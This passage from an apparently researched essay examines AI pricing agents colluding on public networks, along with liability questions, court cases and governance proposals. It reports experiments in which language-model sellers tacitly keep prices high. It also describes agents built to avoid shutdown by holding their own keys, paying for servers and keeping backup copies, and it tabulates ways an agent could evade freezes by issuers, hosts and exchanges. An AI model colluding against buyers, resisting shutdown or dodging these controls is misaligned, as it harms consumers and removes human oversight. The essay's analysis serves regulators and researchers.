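The objection is partly right, since most differences between sellers reduced the price increase, and with five sellers the increase nearly disappeared. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price, so the figure for three does not mean that they collude more easily. The competitive price also normally falls as sellers join, which leaves more room for prices to rise above it.

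But when the models differed in size, the larger one led and the smaller one followed, which stabilised the high price. A market with many brands may therefore be less diverse than it looks if the sellers rent a few closely related models.

The sellers in these pricing experiments also could not sign binding contracts. A short-sighted agent undermines tacit collusion because it gives little weight to a future price war, but the $16 deposit would deter it immediately. Experiments without contracts may therefore underestimate what a cartel could achieve on a public network.

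Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins in local markets with two sellers rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that similar sellers collude more easily. Fish and colleagues cite evidence that firms using AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, although these firms may differ in other ways. Keppo and colleagues note that pricing by language models is too recent for large public datasets.

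Newer models do not seem to solve the problem by themselves. In a pilot reported in *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two GPT-6-Luna agents set prices against each other under Fish and colleagues' instructions. The aim was to test whether collusion survives when somebody removes the incentive for it or replaces one of the colluders, but the pilot could not answer this because even fresh agents did not price competitively. Instructions not to collude can help, as Keppo and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini. But Cahyono cites a study in which a rule given only in the instructions was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked. An owner who profits from high prices also has little reason to instruct an agent not to collude.

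### What a public ledger reveals

A cartel contract on a public ledger is unusually good evidence because it contains the agreed price and the penalty, the members signed it, and nobody can destroy the record. But publicity also helps the cartel, because every member can immediately see when another undercuts it. Unequal access to past prices weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. A public ledger removes that inequality and supplies the full price history that kept prices high in Bichler and colleagues' tests. Encrypting prices would reduce both effects but make an investigator's work harder.

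Colluders can also hide the terms of their contract or move it to another network, so an investigator may need help from one of them. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) shows how contracts could encourage such help in outsourced computing, where a client gives the same job to two cloud companies and compares their answers.

Suppose the client pays two companies $10 each to do the same job, which costs each of them $4, and takes a $12 deposit from each. If their answers differ, somebody reruns the job and the honest company receives the cheat's deposit. A company whose partner invents an answer then earns 10 − 4 + 12 = $18 by working honestly, but only $10 by submitting the same invented answer. However, the two can sign a secret contract under which either loses $15 for submitting a different answer. Honest work then earns only $3, so both cheat.

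The client can counter by rewarding the first company that secretly reports the plot and supplies the right answer. That company still submits the invented answer in public, so it keeps its $15. If the client refunds the company's $12 deposit and gives it the other company's deposit, the company again earns $18. Each company now has a reason to betray the other, so neither can rely on the secret contract. The researchers built these contracts on Ethereum, so the method is technically feasible.

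Competition authorities use the same idea when they waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. On a public network, a bounty could go to the first seller that reveals a price-fixing contract, and that seller would keep its price at $5 until the authority acted. The bounty must not exceed what the authority takes from the other members. Otherwise one person could create two sellers, have them sign a cartel contract and report it for profit. The method also fails when one owner runs all the sellers, because none of them will report the others.

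### Agents that nobody can switch off

Authorities can question a seller's owner, but an agent may not have an owner they can find. A developer can generate an agent's private key inside secure hardware, so that nobody, including the developer, can take its money. The agent can then pay for its own server and keep a copy of itself on another server in case the first host shuts it down. If it uses an open model, it also doesn't need an account with an AI company.

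An agent without an off switch can make more credible promises, which gives developers a commercial reason to build one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a user can escape some commitments by shutting the agent down. But if an agent without an off switch malfunctions or joins a cartel, nobody can stop it.

Few agents could earn enough to pay for their own servers from the x402 payments measured so far. If a suitable server costs $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month, the $5,000 to $11,000 that Hodge estimates all agents spend each month would pay for only three to seven servers, even if the agents receiving the money had no other costs. An agent could also pay for its server with an initial gift, trading profits or theft, so the small market is not a reliable safeguard.

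Deposits still work on an ownerless agent that tries to keep its money. But if the agent has $1,000 and causes $50,000 of damage, its victims can recover at most $1,000 and have nobody to sue for the rest.

### Developer, deployer, funder or host?

If an agent told to maximise revenue signs the $5 contract, the case for liability is strongest against the deployer, who chose the goal, could have prohibited such contracts and receives the profit. But the deployer may be anonymous on a public network.

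The model's developer is easier to find and could train the model to refuse price-fixing contracts, which would cover thousands of deployers at once. But a developer that released the model for anyone to download cannot monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. Unlimited liability might therefore end open releases and leave the market to a few large companies.

Funders supply the deposit and share the profits. This is a good reason to hold a main investor responsible, but a weak reason to hold someone responsible who owns a thousandth of a percent of an agent's tokens and has no say in its conduct. A host often cannot see what its customers' programs do, so holding the host liable only if it ignores a valid order to stop makes more sense.

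The cause of the harm may also be hard to establish. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists possible causes including a faulty model, bad input data, a malicious user and an attack by another agent. Harm can also arise when agents that each work as intended interact, as when two pricing agents gradually stop undercutting each other. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much like a corporation.

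Unlike a corporation, two agents that met through a price list have no shared assets, directors or registration. Group liability could also let owners blame an entity that has no money. The proposal would be more useful if the group had to hold capital or insurance, and if its owners had to pay when it had neither.

### What courts and regulators have done

Courts have dealt with parts of this problem, mostly in cases without AI agents. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a former e-commerce executive for agreeing with competitors to use pricing algorithms to coordinate poster prices on Amazon. Using software was no defence, because people had made the agreement. A signed cartel contract should be just as easy to classify.

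The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using current data of this kind to recommend rents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also prohibits using shared pricing algorithms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. These measures are less useful against agents that independently keep prices high using public data. Keppo and colleagues cite a senior Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

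Two US cases tested whether decentralisation puts a project beyond the law. In one, the founders of a trading service had handed it to Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose token holders voted on its decisions. In 2023 a federal court ruled that Ooki DAO was a "person" that the commodities regulator could sue, and ordered it to pay about $644,000. Nobody defended it in court, so the ruling did not face a full legal challenge.

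The outcome was different for Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where money came from. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, but an appeals court ruled in 2024 that contracts nobody can own or change are not property under the sanctions law. Prosecutors had also charged two of the developers, and a jury convicted one of them on one of three counts in 2025. Courts may still hold the people who wrote or used the code responsible, even when the law does not apply to the code itself.

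A new EU directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI. Member states must apply it from December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as an inflated price or a forfeited deposit. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Where authorities can still intervene

An agent needs money, computing power and customers, so authorities can put pressure on the companies that supply them.

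| Company | What it can do | How an agent can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the tokens at an address | Exchange them for ether first |
| Hosting company | Switch off the server | Move to another host or private hardware |
| Model provider | Close the account | Use an open model |
| Currency exchange | Identify customers and block withdrawals | Trade through a smart contract |

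Stablecoin issuers are probably the most effective of these for now, because almost all x402 payments use USDC. Its issuer, Circle, froze about $75,000 in USDC linked to Tornado Cash when the sanctions began. An agent can avoid USDC, but it would lose customers that pay only in dollars. Each workaround in the table has a similar drawback, so an agent that escapes all four companies may survive but struggle to do business.

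The same powers can harm innocent people. An issuer that freezes the wrong address can make an honest agent miss a deadline and lose its deposit. A government could also use these companies to silence critics. Public notice of each freeze and a quick appeal would reduce the danger.

### Proposals for governing agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether someone planned them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily their problems can spread to the human economy. They expect a spontaneous and open economy by default. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices.

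They suggest partly separating the two economies, for instance by giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money. AI overseers would watch transactions, a second automated layer could freeze suspicious ones, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. They recommend supervised trials first, for example with a city's delivery vehicles.

Sealing off an economy is difficult on a public network, where anyone can create a market between an agent currency and a stablecoin. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single party controls how open the economy is, and that a completely sealed one would be useless. The oversight they propose also requires someone who can freeze transactions. The AI overseers might share the blind spots of the agents they watch, or cooperate with them.

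Chan and colleagues would leave markets open but tie agents to accountable people or companies. An agent could carry an identifier, certificates about its properties and a link to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name secret unless someone had a legal reason to request it. The link to an owner would help victims when the agent itself has too little money to compensate them. Proof of personhood could show that a real person stands behind an agent without naming them.

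The weak point is whoever issues the certificates. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it hadn't. Leaked identity records could also endanger whistleblowers. No intermediary can monitor an agent that somebody runs at home, so Chan and colleagues suggest that the people and agents who deal with it report incidents. They also want harmful actions to be reversible, as fraudulent bank payments are, but admit that this could make owners less careful.

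Other proposals would let on-chain organisations make the rules. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separating the powers to set rules, carry out work and judge disputes. Smart contracts would enforce the rules, and a "Judicial DAO" would handle serious disputes. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) proposes a "social contract" on a blockchain, with rewards and penalties for both people and AI agents. Gemach D.A.T.A. I, the third author, is an AI trading agent.

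Neither proposal has been shown to protect outsiders. Ruan works for the foundation behind the network he recommends, his main example is a design exercise, and he acknowledges that the legitimacy of DAO rule needs more work. If votes depend on tokens, large holders could control the court, as they can control scoring on Bittensor. The buyers in the cartel example would also need a right to complain to a court whose rules they never accepted. Tomašev and colleagues cite the worry that DAOs could weaken states, which stop people from buying and selling certain things.

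### Open networks or dominant platforms

Advocates of public networks see a few dominant platforms as the greater danger. A platform can remove a cartel quickly, but it can also favour its own agents, raise its fees or exclude a competitor. Sun and colleagues make this case for decentralised commitments, although they list collusive pricing among the harms algorithmic agents can cause. Tomašev and colleagues, although they work for one of the largest technology companies, also want open standards so that agents can move between platforms.

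Platforms may also harm buyers without making any agreement. *Institutional AI* cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. A buyer on an open network can at least switch to another shopping agent or seller without losing access to the market.

Open access does not guarantee competition. Block building on Ethereum and stake on Bittensor are highly concentrated. Buyers are better protected if newcomers can enter the market and somebody can stop a cartel. One way to get both protections is to let anonymous agents make small purchases but require an identifiable owner for agents that hold large deposits or sell to many customers. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges could enforce this rule at the addresses they serve, though a seller could try to stay below the limit by splitting its business among many addresses.
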